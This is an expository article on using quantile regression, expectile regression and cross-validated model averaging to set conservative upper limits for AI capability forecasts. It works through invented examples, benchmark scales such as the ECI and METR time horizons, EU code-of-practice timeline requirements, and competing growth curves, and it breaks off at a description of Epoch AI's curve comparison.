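# Quantile regression, expectile regression and cross-validated model averaging for upper-tail forecasts of AI capability

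## What a conservative upper-tail forecast of AI capability is

An upper-tail forecast of AI capability is a level that future AI systems should exceed only with a small, stated probability. The more familiar central forecast is the most likely level or the median. One way to make an upper-tail forecast is to fit several growth curves to past data, penalizing predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high. This is quantile regression if the penalty is proportional to the error and expectile regression if it is proportional to the squared error. The forecaster then averages the curves, choosing the weights by cross-validation, which means checking how well a weighted average predicts observations left out of the fit. Researchers have studied each of these parts separately, but no known study tests the combination on AI capability data.

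People who must prepare before a capability arrives need such a forecast. Suppose a government planner needs defences in place before AI models can run serious cyberattacks without human help, and the defences take a year to build. The planner must estimate now what next year's models might be able to do. British officials and legislators already doubt that preparation is keeping pace. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems. A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

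A central forecast serves this planner badly even when it is a good one. Some are good. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, though too low on revenue growth. But outcomes exceed even a perfect median forecast half the time, so defences built to the median level will be too weak about every second year.

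In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND advise planners not to treat forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around". They compare the problem to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack on the scale of 9/11 even if they think one unlikely. This supports looking past the centre of the forecast, but they also give reasons not to put an exact probability on the limit. They would rather have planners work through plausible and costly scenarios than debate precise probabilities, and they point out that nobody can check a forecaster's record on artificial general intelligence, which has not arrived. The objection is weaker for benchmark scores, because new models appear every few months and a forecaster can count how often they exceeded a stated limit. Sarma and colleagues also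 allow that people may forecast short, well-specified questions reliably while doing badly on long and vague ones.

From here on, a conservative forecast is a limit that AI progress rarely exceeds. The planner needs this kind of forecast, which lies above the central one, just as an engineer who rates a bridge conservatively assumes a heavier load than it will probably ever carry. "Conservative" can also have the opposite meaning. A company that budgets conservatively for its AI sales assumes slow progress, so that it does not spend money it may never earn, and its figure lies below the central forecast from the same data.

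### What forecasters measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For frontier language models, the most capable available at a given date, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Forecasters like to use compute because it depends on chips and budgets, which they can track before a model exists. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, data or size. A common form is L = E + A·C^(−a), where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is training compute, and E, A and a are fitted constants. As compute grows, the error falls towards the floor E.

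Planners look to benchmarks because errors in predicting text do not concern them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Benchmark scores saturate, meaning that they cluster near the top of the scale as models improve. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues describe later models clustering in the high 80s. An upper limit of 100 percent is always correct but gives the planner no information, because no model can score higher.

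The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the ceiling by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and then assume that

predicted score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 percent on it. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks; the ECI applies the same approach to newer data and in different units. The scale has no top, provided that someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

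The drawback is that one number stands for everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that mixes text and images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. A planner worried about cyberattacks should therefore not treat a limit on the index as a limit on hacking skill.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human expert needs, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.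 The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, and it does not mean that the model can do half of every job of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

This measure has a practical ceiling too. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a forecaster set next year's limit at, say, 100 hours, nobody could tell with those tasks whether a new model had exceeded it.

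### Three different upper limits

Whatever the scale, a figure that someone calls an "upper limit at 95 percent" can be one of three things:

- The capability boundary is a high quantile of the scores of models trained with a given amount of compute. The 0.95 quantile is the value below which 95 percent of those scores fall.
- An upper confidence limit for the trend shows how high the fitted line itself might plausibly run, given that the forecaster drew it through a limited number of points.
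- An upper limit for the next frontier model is the level that the model's own score should exceed only 5 percent of the time.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. The frontier trend on some index stands at 160 today and rises by 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI reports for the ECI frontier since the first reasoning models. The central forecast for a model due in a year is therefore 174. The trend line has a standard error of 2 points at that date, and individual frontier models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5, with both errors normally distributed. The upper confidence limit for the trend is 174 + 1.645 × 2, or about 177.3. The limit for the next model includes both sources of uncertainty, which combine as √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4, so it is 174 + 1.645 × 5.4, or about 182.9. Also in this example, 95 percent of existing models trained with 10^26 FLOP score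 below 158.

| Quantity | Value | Chance that the next frontier model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability boundary at 10^26 FLOP | 158 | over 99% |
| Upper confidence limit for the trend | 177.3 | about 27% |
| Upper limit for the next frontier model | 182.9 | 5% |

All three figures are labelled "95 percent", but only 182.9 is the one the planner needs. The capability boundary describes models that developers have already trained, whereas the next frontier model will probably use more compute and better methods. The boundary is still the right quantity for some purposes. For instance, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would use the capability boundary to estimate how capable a model just under that threshold could be.

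Using the confidence limit for the trend is the easier mistake to make, because statistical software prints it by default and it looks like a forecast. It also becomes a worse substitute for the next model's limit as data accumulate, because more data locate the line more precisely but don't reduce the scatter of individual models around it. If new observations halve the standard error of the line, the confidence limit drops to 175.6, while the limit for the next model barely moves, to 182.4.

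Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, that amounts to 1.65 units of growth at the central rate and about 2.0 at the upper end. The upper figure is not a ceiling for the best model of 2028, because the interval covers only the average pace and leaves out the scatter of individual models around it. The projection also depends on the pace holding, and they call the extrapolation naive because it does not account for whatever drives the trend.

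Even the right kind of limit covers only one model at a time. If five developers each release a model next year, and each model has an independent 5 percent chance of passing 182.9, the chance that at least one passes it is about 23 percent. A planner concerned about whichever model turns out strongest needs a higher limit, set for the best of the five.

### How unequal costs fix the level

Why 95 percent, and not 80 or 99.9? The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Say that every point by which the forecast falls short of the outcome costs the planner 19 units, in damage that the defences fail to prevent, and every point by which it overshoots costs 1 unit, in needless defences. Now raise the limit by one small step. If the outcome lies below the limit, which has some probability p, the step wastes 1 unit per point. If the outcome lies above, with probability 1 − p, the step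 saves 19. Raising the limit pays as long as 19 × (1 − p) is larger than p, and the two sides balance at p = 0.95. In general, when underprediction costs u per point and overprediction costs o, the best forecast is the quantile at level

τ = u / (u + o).

If a missed attack is nine times as bad as an idle defence, the formula gives the 0.90 quantile, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the formula gives the 0.99 quantile. The formula gives the median when the two are equally bad, so a planner who uses a median forecast is in effect making that assumption. Quantile regression uses the same unequal weighting to penalise errors when fitting a curve.

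In the invented example, the average cost of planning for the central forecast of 174 is about 43 units. Planning for 182.9 reduces it to about 11, but the cost rises to 26 for a limit of 200 and 126 for a limit of 300. Any limit above about 217 has a higher average cost than the central forecast. In practice, no outcome would exceed a limit of 300, so a forecaster judged only by how seldom outcomes exceed the limit would look flawless. But the planner would pay for defences against models that nobody is going to build, or hold back useful systems for no reason, and would probably stop listening to the forecaster. A good limit therefore has to be low as well as safe. Forecasters judge safety by coverage, the share of outcomes at or below the limit, and should prefer the lowest limit that has the right coverage.

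The weak point of this argument is its assumption that costs grow in proportion to the error. Some harms are all-or-nothing. If a model can get through the defences, the damage is the same whether it clears them by one point or by twenty. The best limit then depends on the shape of the forecast distribution as well as on the costs, so no fixed cost ratio determines the quantile level. The ratio itself can't be calculated from a formula either. Sarma and colleagues remark that a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Two such people could accept the same forecast distribution and still want different quantiles of it.

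A very high ratio also makes the limit hard to check. Of 40 frontier releases, about two should exceed a correct 0.95 limit. On average, fewer than one should exceed a correct 0.99 limit, so it would be hard to tell from them whether that limit was correct or far too high.

### What the EU code and company policies ask for

The EU comes closest to asking developers for forecasts of this kind. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1, they must also give "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier they have already reached. They must justify these estimates, which "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions",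 and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

The measure allows developers to give a distribution but does not require one. It also does not specify a percentile that the estimate must cover or require developers to compare earlier estimates with what happened. Measure 4.1 comes closest to a calibration check. It covers the safety margin that developers apply when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment and for uncertainties in the assessment, and the European Commission gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example.

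The code is voluntary, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains, but it shows how signatories can meet the Act's binding duties. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding documents from developers, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. She adds that developers still partly define what counts as safe, or even as "frontier", by their own criteria. Their timelines also depend on these criteria, so two companies may be forecasting the arrival of quite different tiers.

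The date that the code calls for and the level that the planner wanted can both be read from the same forecast, as long as the frontier never falls. If there is a 5 percent chance that the frontier passes some tier within a year, then one year is the 0.05 quantile of the arrival date, and the tier is the 0.95 quantile of the frontier's level a year from now. The upper tail of capability therefore corresponds to the early tail of the arrival date. In the invented example, the trend line reaches a tier at 183 after about 20 months, but a planner who will accept a 5 percent risk has to be ready in 12 months.

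METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers who want to follow the code, includes a form for these estimates, with blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date. The planner should use the 10th, which corresponds to the 0.90 quantile of capability and so treats underestimating capability as nine times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount.

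Developers publish less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU code. It sets out tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but gives no dates for reaching them. Any estimates in the full version go to the EU's AI Office, which signatories must give unredacted access. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This cautious rule guards against underrating an existing model, but gives planners no advance warning about the next one.

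Anthropic has gone further and acted on an expectation. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in a securities filing that it now counted this threshold as met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this judgement on the models it expects to build and on its general pace of progress, not on anything it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The sentence in the filing gives no probability for the expectation, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company acted on a central forecast or a cautious one.

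Waiting to observe a crossing would not have been a safe alternative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When the review was published on 5 November, nearly four months later, METR still could not say for certain whether they had, despite extensive access to non-public data.

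## How quantiles and expectiles describe the upper tail

Quantiles and expectiles come from the same asymmetric loss function and differ only in an exponent. Write y for the outcome, θ for the forecast and u = y − θ for the error, which is positive when the forecast was too low. The loss is

|τ − 1{u ≤ 0}| · |u|^p,

where 1{u ≤ 0} equals 1 if the outcome lies at or below the forecast and 0 if it lies above. The first factor therefore puts a weight of τ on underprediction and 1 − τ on overprediction.

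With p = 1 this is the pinball loss, and the forecast that minimizes expected loss is the quantile at level τ. With p = 2 the loss uses squared errors, and the forecast that minimizes it in expectation is the expectile at level τ. At τ = 0.5 the quantile is the median and the expectile is the mean. Gu, Liu and Zhang (2025) use this form in *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions* because it lets them prove results for both cases at once.

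Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that the minimisation problem behind ordinary sample quantiles carries over to linear regression. Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, replaced absolute errors with squared ones and argued that the resulting estimators behave much like regression quantiles but are easier to calculate. Schulze Waltrup, Sobotka and colleagues (2015), in *Expectile and quantile regression*, trace the squared version to an earlier paper by Aigner and co-authors (1976) on production frontiers, which describe the most output that firms get from given inputs. A capability boundary is much the same, with training compute as the input.

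### What each one balances

For p = 1, the planner's cost argument from the previous section applies, with τ as the cost per point of underprediction and 1 − τ as the cost per point of overprediction. At the best forecast the two sides balance:

(1 − τ) · P(y ≤ θ) = τ · P(y > θ), which gives P(y ≤ θ) = τ.

Only the number of outcomes on each side matters. When p = 2, a small step in the forecast changes each squared error by an amount proportional to the error itself, so distant outcomes matter more than near ones. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

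(1 − τ) · E[(θ − y)⁺] = τ · E[(y − θ)⁺],

where (θ − y)⁺ is the distance from an outcome up to the forecast, and zero if the outcome lies above it, while (y − θ)⁺ is the same for the other side. Rearranging the equation, one finds that a share τ of the total distance between the outcomes and θ lies below θ. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) gives the same reading of the condition. A 0.95 quantile has 95 percent of the outcomes below it, whereas a 0.95 expectile has 95 percent of the distance below it.

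Suppose there are ten outcomes, the numbers 1 to 9 and 20, and τ = 0.8. Eight outcomes lie below 8.5 with a weight of 0.2 each, and two lie above it with a weight of 0.8 each, so the total weight on each side is 1.6. The counts are the same anywhere between 8 and 9, so any value from 8 to 9 is a 0.8 quantile, and statistical software returns one by convention.

The 0.8 expectile is about 9.6. Nine outcomes lie below it, at a total distance of 41.5, and 0.2 × 41.5 is 8.3. The only outcome above it is 20, at a distance of 10.4, and 0.8 × 10.4 is also 8.3.

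A reweighted mean is a more intuitive way to reach 9.6. Philipps (2022) explains in *Interpreting Expectiles* that an expectile is the value that would be the mean if outcomes above it were more likely than they are. Bergstrand, Clance and Santos Silva, in *Poisson-based expectiles*, give the factor that multiplies the weight of those outcomes as τ/(1 − τ), which is 4 here. If the 20 occurred four times instead of once, the mean of the resulting thirteen numbers would be 125/13, or about 9.6.

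Software can find the expectile by repeating this reweighting until the mean stops changing. The plain mean is 6.5. Four outcomes (7, 8, 9 and 20) lie above it, and counting each of them four times moves the mean to 8.95. Only 9 and 20 lie above 8.95, and counting just those two four times gives 9.5. Only 20 lies above 9.5, and counting it alone four times moves the mean to 9.6, where it stays. *Optimal expectile smoothing* (Schnabel and Eilers, 2009) reports that the same procedure needs only a handful of rounds for whole curves. For a plain sample, *An expectile computation cookbook* (Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve, 2023) derives an exact formula that avoids the repetition and requires only a search for the number of outcomes below the expectile.

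If the 20 is changed to 200, the 0.8 quantile stays between 8 and 9, because two outcomes still lie above it, but the 0.8 expectile jumps to 65, far from every number in the data. The 0.2 expectile, which is meant to describe the lower part of the data, also rises, from 4.3 to 10.3, which is above nine of the ten outcomes. Expectiles move this way because they depend on the whole distribution, while a quantile depends on the distribution around one point. *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022) reports that the statistician Roger Koenker described this difference by calling quantiles local and expectiles global.

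### Equal levels do not give equal protection

For a normal distribution, the 0.95 quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the 0.95 expectile lies only 1.14 above it. The chance of exceeding that expectile is about 13 percent, compared with 5 percent for the quantile. In the earlier invented example, the central forecast for next year's frontier model was 174 and the combined standard deviation was 5.4. A forecaster who fitted a 0.95 expectile there and labelled it a 95 percent limit would report 180.1 instead of the correct 182.9.

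For a normal distribution, an expectile needs a higher level than a quantile to reach the same point in the upper tail. The 0.95 quantile equals the expectile at a level of about 0.988, and Schulze Waltrup and colleagues calculate that the 0.99 quantile corresponds to an expectile level of about 0.9985. Because these expectile levels are so close together near 1, a small error in the level matters a good deal. According to the tables of Daouia and colleagues, the 0.98 and 0.99 expectiles lie 1.478 and 1.717 standard deviations above the mean, and the chances of exceeding them are about 7 and 4.3 percent.

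Distributions with other shapes need a level other than 0.988. The values below follow from the balance condition and the formulas that Daouia and colleagues collect. The Student t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, which get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease.

| Shape of the distribution | Share of outcomes at or below the 0.95 expectile | Expectile level that matches the 0.95 quantile |
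|---|---|---|
| Uniform (flat between two bounds) | 81% | 0.997 |
| Normal | 87% | 0.988 |
| Exponential | 92% | 0.976 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 92% | 0.970 |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 95% | 0.950 |

A long upper tail adds distance above the forecast, so the expectile has to rise to restore the balance. For the Student t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, quantiles and expectiles are equal at every level. When tails are heavier than that, extreme expectiles lie above the quantiles of the same level, so a 0.95 expectile can also be too cautious. *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* reports Paul Eilers's advice not to compare the two at equal levels, and notes that published work often does so anyway.

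The forecaster therefore needs to know the shape of the distribution to choose the level, but the shape of the upper tail is uncertain. The forecaster can assume a shape, such as the normal. Another approach, which Schulze Waltrup and colleagues credit to Bradley Efron, is to fit many expectiles and calculate the share of observations below each. This is simple, but they find it imprecise at extreme levels. Their own method estimates the whole distribution from a fine grid of expectiles and then reads the quantiles off it. It never failed in 6,000 attempts in their simulations, though they call it numerically demanding. With 499 observations and 459 expectiles, each conversion took about seven seconds.

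### Hours and log hours

METR's time horizons tend to grow multiplicatively, so a forecaster would naturally fit a trend to the logarithm of the horizon and convert the result back into hours for the planner. Converting a quantile of log hours gives the same quantile of hours, because the conversion keeps outcomes in the same order and so leaves the same outcomes below the limit.

An expectile depends on whether the forecaster works in hours or log hours, because taking logarithms changes the distances between outcomes. As an invented example, suppose that next year's horizon has a median of 4 hours and that its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The 0.95 quantile is 20.7 hours on either scale. The 0.95 expectile is 12.5 hours if the forecaster calculates it in log hours and converts it to hours, but 19.7 hours if the forecaster calculates it directly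 in hours. About 87 percent of outcomes fall below 12.5 hours and 94 percent below 19.7.

Converting hours to minutes, or adding a constant to a capability index, changes an expectile exactly as it changes the outcomes. Only nonlinear conversions cause problems, such as taking logarithms or using the S-shaped curve that relates capability to percentage scores. The forecaster can still use an expectile as an upper limit in these cases by first converting it to a quantile on the scale of the fit, then changing the scale.

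### From one number to a curve

Regression replaces the single forecast θ with a curve. In the simplest case, the forecast for a model with log training compute x is a + b·x, and the forecaster chooses a and b to minimise the total loss over all past models. Across the whole data set, roughly a share τ of the models then lies below a quantile line, while the models below an expectile line account for a share τ of the total vertical distance between the models and that line.

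This allows the upper edge of the data to have its own slope. The limit of 182.9 in the earlier example came from adding a fixed margin to the trend, which assumes that models scatter equally widely at every date. If they scatter more widely as compute grows, a 0.95 line fitted to the data rises faster than the line through the middle. But the fit does not guarantee the right coverage at each level of compute. A straight 0.95 line can lie too high for small models and too low for large ones and still have 95 percent of all the models beneath it.

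Matching expectile levels to quantile levels is also harder in regression. If the errors keep the same shape everywhere and differ only in location and spread, one expectile level matches the 0.95 quantile along the whole line. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* notes this correspondence for such distributions, called location-scale families. If the upper tail grows longer as compute increases, no single expectile level matches the quantile everywhere, and an expectile line with the right coverage for small models has the wrong coverage at the frontier.

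Lines fitted separately at several levels may also cross. For example, if the 0.90 line is 150 + 10t and the 0.95 line is 156 + 8t, where t is the number of years since the data began, the lines meet after three years. After four years, the forecast would give the frontier a 10 percent chance of passing 190 and a 5 percent chance of passing 188, which is impossible.

Schulze Waltrup and colleagues counted crossings in simulated data. They drew x at random between −1 and 1, set y = 4 + 3x plus an error, fitted lines at eleven levels, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size and type of error. For the expectile lines they used the levels that match the quantiles. These are their counts for two pairs of upper lines when the errors were normal:

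| Lines | Observations | Data sets in which quantile lines cross | Data sets in which expectile lines cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 49 | 433 | 8 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 199 | 37 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 499 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.98 | 49 | 680 | 48 |
| 0.95 and 0.98 | 199 | 130 | 2 |
| 0.95 and 0.98 | 499 | 12 | 0 |

With about fifty observations, separately fitted quantile lines are nearly useless for comparing neighbouring upper levels. Expectile lines cross less often, but this advantage shrinks when the tails are heavier. For Student t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and 499 observations, the 0.95 and 0.98 quantile lines crossed in 37 data sets, and the matching expectile lines crossed in 23.

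These counts cover only crossings within the observed range of x, but a forecaster has to look beyond it. If the upper of two straight lines is flatter than the lower one, they will cross in the future. To avoid crossings, statisticians can fit all the levels together under the constraint that a higher level never falls below a lower one, or sort the fitted values at each x afterwards. Either method has to extend to the forecast date, and it only makes the limits consistent with one another, so all of them may still be too low.

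### Arguments for expectiles and for quantiles

The original argument for expectiles was convenience, because squared errors give a smooth loss while the pinball loss has a kink at zero. Bousselmi and Ciuperca (2026), in *Model selection by cross-validation in an expectile linear regression*, still list the differentiable loss as an advantage because it often makes estimates more precise and theory easier. However, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference for high-dimensional linear expectile regression with de-biasing method* that the slope of the expectile loss has a kink at zero, so standard theorems that need two derivatives do not apply. For AI forecasting, ease of computation hardly matters any more, because quantile regression is a linear programming problem that a laptop solves almost instantly for a few hundred models.

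Precision is a better reason to consider expectiles. Estimates of upper quantiles depend on very few observations. With 20 independent outcomes, there is a 36 percent chance that none reaches the true 0.95 quantile, so a forecaster may have no data showing where it lies. An expectile also takes into account how far every other observation lies from it. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues tested whether this helps by estimating quantiles both directly and from a grid of expectiles, in samples of 199 and 499 observations. For normal and Student t data, the typical error of the expectile-based estimates was 5 to 10 percent smaller than that of smoothed direct estimates, but only for quantiles towards the middle of the distribution. With 1,000 observations, they found that direct estimates of extreme quantiles were biased, while expectiles at the matching level stayed stable.

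That is encouraging for a planner with few data, but the evidence comes from simulated distributions with finite variance and from larger samples than a list of frontier models usually provides. Bousselmi and Ciuperca also assume a finite variance, as is usual in expectile regression, and the gain in precision may disappear without it. The comparison of extreme levels used expectile levels that match the quantiles, and a real forecaster has to estimate those levels. An expectile gains precision by using the bulk of the data to set the limit, so the limit will be wrong despite its precision if the bulk is a poor guide to the tail.

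The 0.95 quantile, however, is by definition the limit the planner asked for, and anyone can check it later by counting how often outcomes exceeded it. Checking an expectile that way requires first working out what coverage it should have.

*Bayesian Geoadditive Expectile Regression* (2013) calls this the usual objection to expectiles and answers that an expectile is a kind of tail average, probably no harder to interpret than a variance. This is a fair answer for a researcher who wants to describe a distribution, but a planner deciding when defences must be ready needs the probability. The better reply is that the forecaster can convert expectiles into quantiles, though this means accepting that the quantile was the goal all along and the expectile is a means of estimating it.

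Expectiles are also attractive in finance because, as Daouia and colleagues note, they are the only risk measures that are both coherent and elicitable. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of two merged portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks, a rule that quantiles can break. A risk measure is elicitable if the correct forecast minimizes the expected value of some loss function, and quantiles also meet this condition. Coherence matters to banks, which add up losses, but is of little use to a capability forecaster, who does not add one model's score to another's.

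The expectile could still suit the planner better. If a shortfall of 20 points does four times as much damage as a shortfall of 10, the pinball loss understates the danger of large misses. The expectile would be the right forecast if the cost of overshooting also grew with the square of the error. But idle defences probably cost close to a fixed amount per point, so neither loss fits such a planner well. Even if the expectile did minimise the planner's expected loss, it wouldn't provide a limit with a known chance of being exceeded.

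Gu and colleagues recommend p = 1 (quantiles) when a forecaster wants to reduce the influence of outliers, and p = 2 (expectiles) when large errors deserve a larger penalty, as in finance or security. For AI data, the choice depends on why a point is extreme. If the 200 in the earlier example comes from a model that saw the test questions during training, raising the limit to 65, as the expectile does, is a mistake. If it is a real breakthrough, the quantile limit between 8 and 9 is dangerously low, and it would be the same even if the breakthrough had been ten times larger.

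At the levels planners care about, quantiles are also less resistant to extreme values than their reputation suggests. A quantile at level τ resists extreme high values only while they make up less than a share 1 − τ of the data, which is 5 percent at τ = 0.95. In the sample of ten, a single outcome is 10 percent of the data, and the 0.95 quantile is the largest value. With so few data, the quantile is less robust than the expectile. When the largest value changes from 20 to 200, the 0.95 quantile also rises from 20 to 200, while the 0.95 expectile rises from 15.2 to 137.3.

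Jiang, Lin and Zhou (2019), in *The kth power expectile regression*, propose a compromise between quantiles and expectiles, with an exponent p above 1 and at most 2. A lower exponent reduces the effect of distant outcomes on the fit. As with expectiles, the level τ does not give the share of outcomes below the curve, so a forecaster who wants a 95 percent limit still has to work out which level provides it.

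## The candidate growth curves and how far they disagree

An asymmetric loss pulls a curve towards the upper edge of the data, but the forecaster first has to choose a formula for the curve. Many formulas can fit the same past models closely, but their predictions diverge after the last observation, the period the planner needs to forecast.

### Curves in training compute

The usual curve for text-prediction error L is the power law introduced earlier, L = E + A·C^(−a). Every tenfold increase in compute C removes the same share of the gap between the error and its floor E, about 21 percent when a = 0.1.

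Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, credit a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and co-authors with the first version that has two inputs:

L = E + B₁·N^(−β₁) + B₂·D^(−β₂),

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the amount of training data. If a developer keeps enlarging the model without adding data, the error gets stuck at E + B₂·D^(−β₂). One scarce input can therefore halt progress while the other keeps growing.

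Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so forecasters often fit them with a sigmoid, or S-curve:

score = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀)·σ(k·(log C − m)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The score starts near s₀, perhaps the score from guessing, and levels off at s₁. It is halfway between them when log C = m, and k sets how steeply it rises. If all the models so far score below the halfway point, the forecaster has almost no evidence about s₁.

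Real progress sometimes bends in ways that neither formula allows. A broken scaling law joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, it is

L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f),

where x is compute or some other input. Apart from the floor, this looks like two straight lines on logarithmic scales. The slope changes by c₁ around the point where x^(c₁) = d. The size of f sets how gradual the bend is, and its sign decides whether progress speeds up or slows down.

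The unified scaling laws of Caballero and colleagues let model size, data, training steps and other settings vary at once. Caballero and colleagues report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with older formulas. One example extrapolates to scales ten times larger in several inputs at once. This is useful to a developer who knows all those inputs, but an outside planner usually doesn't know them for the next frontier model. Each bend in the curve also adds three constants to estimate, and the data contain hardly any evidence of a bend well beyond the largest model so far.

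Forecasting capability over time from a curve in compute also requires a forecast of compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, its base-10 logarithm rises by about 0.7 a year, and a curve in log compute becomes a curve in time with the same shape. If spending growth slows, the curve in time bends even though the scaling law still holds.

### Curves in time

Curves in time extrapolate the frontier without using the inputs. In the table, y is a score on a capability index or the logarithm of a time horizon, and t is time in years. The constants a, b and c differ between rows.

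| Curve | Formula for y | What it implies beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | Reasoning models keep their own pace |
| Piecewise linear | a + bt + c·max(0, t − t₁) | The pace since the bend at t₁ continues |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | Yearly gains grow, but ever more slowly |
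| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | Yearly gains grow by a fixed amount |
| Power law in time | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Yearly gains grow without limit, at a speed set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | Yearly gains multiply by a fixed factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | y becomes infinite at date t₀ |
| Sigmoid | a + b·σ(k(t − t₁)) | y levels off at a + b |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. If y in the table is the logarithm of a time horizon, a single line means exponential growth in hours, and the "exponential" row means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

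The invented frontier from earlier illustrates how little we can learn from the past. It stands at 160 and is rising by 14 points a year. Three curves have exactly that level and slope today, where t is in years from today: the sigmoid 140 + 40σ(1.4t), the exponential 132 + 28e^(0.5t) and the hyperbola 104 + 224/(4 − t).

| Years from today | Sigmoid | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
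| −2 | 142.3 | 142.3 | 141.3 |
| −1 | 147.9 | 149.0 | 148.8 |
| 0 | 160.0 | 160.0 | 160.0 |
| 1 | 172.1 | 178.2 | 178.7 |
| 2 | 177.7 | 208.1 | 216.0 |
| 3 | 179.4 | 257.5 | 328.0 |

Over the past two years, the curves never differ by more than about 1.1 points. Individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, so a forecaster with data on a few dozen models could not tell which curve was right. Two years ahead, the curves differ by 38 points, while the safety margin for a 95 percent limit in the earlier example was only about 9 points.

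### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The fullest comparison on real data is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers every curve in the first table except the sigmoid, and four measures of capability:

| Measure | Content | Earliest cutoff for fitting | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks on one scale | June 2024 | Yes |
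| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Combined Math Index | Several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 Index | Coding with five attempts and no external tools | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI judged the curves by expanding-window validation. The forecaster fits a curve to all data up to a cutoff date, predicts the later data and records the errors, then moves the cutoff forward by one observation and repeats. Every test is therefore a forecast, whereas ordinary cross-validation can leave out a point in the middle of the data, which a curve predicts easily from the neighbours on both sides.

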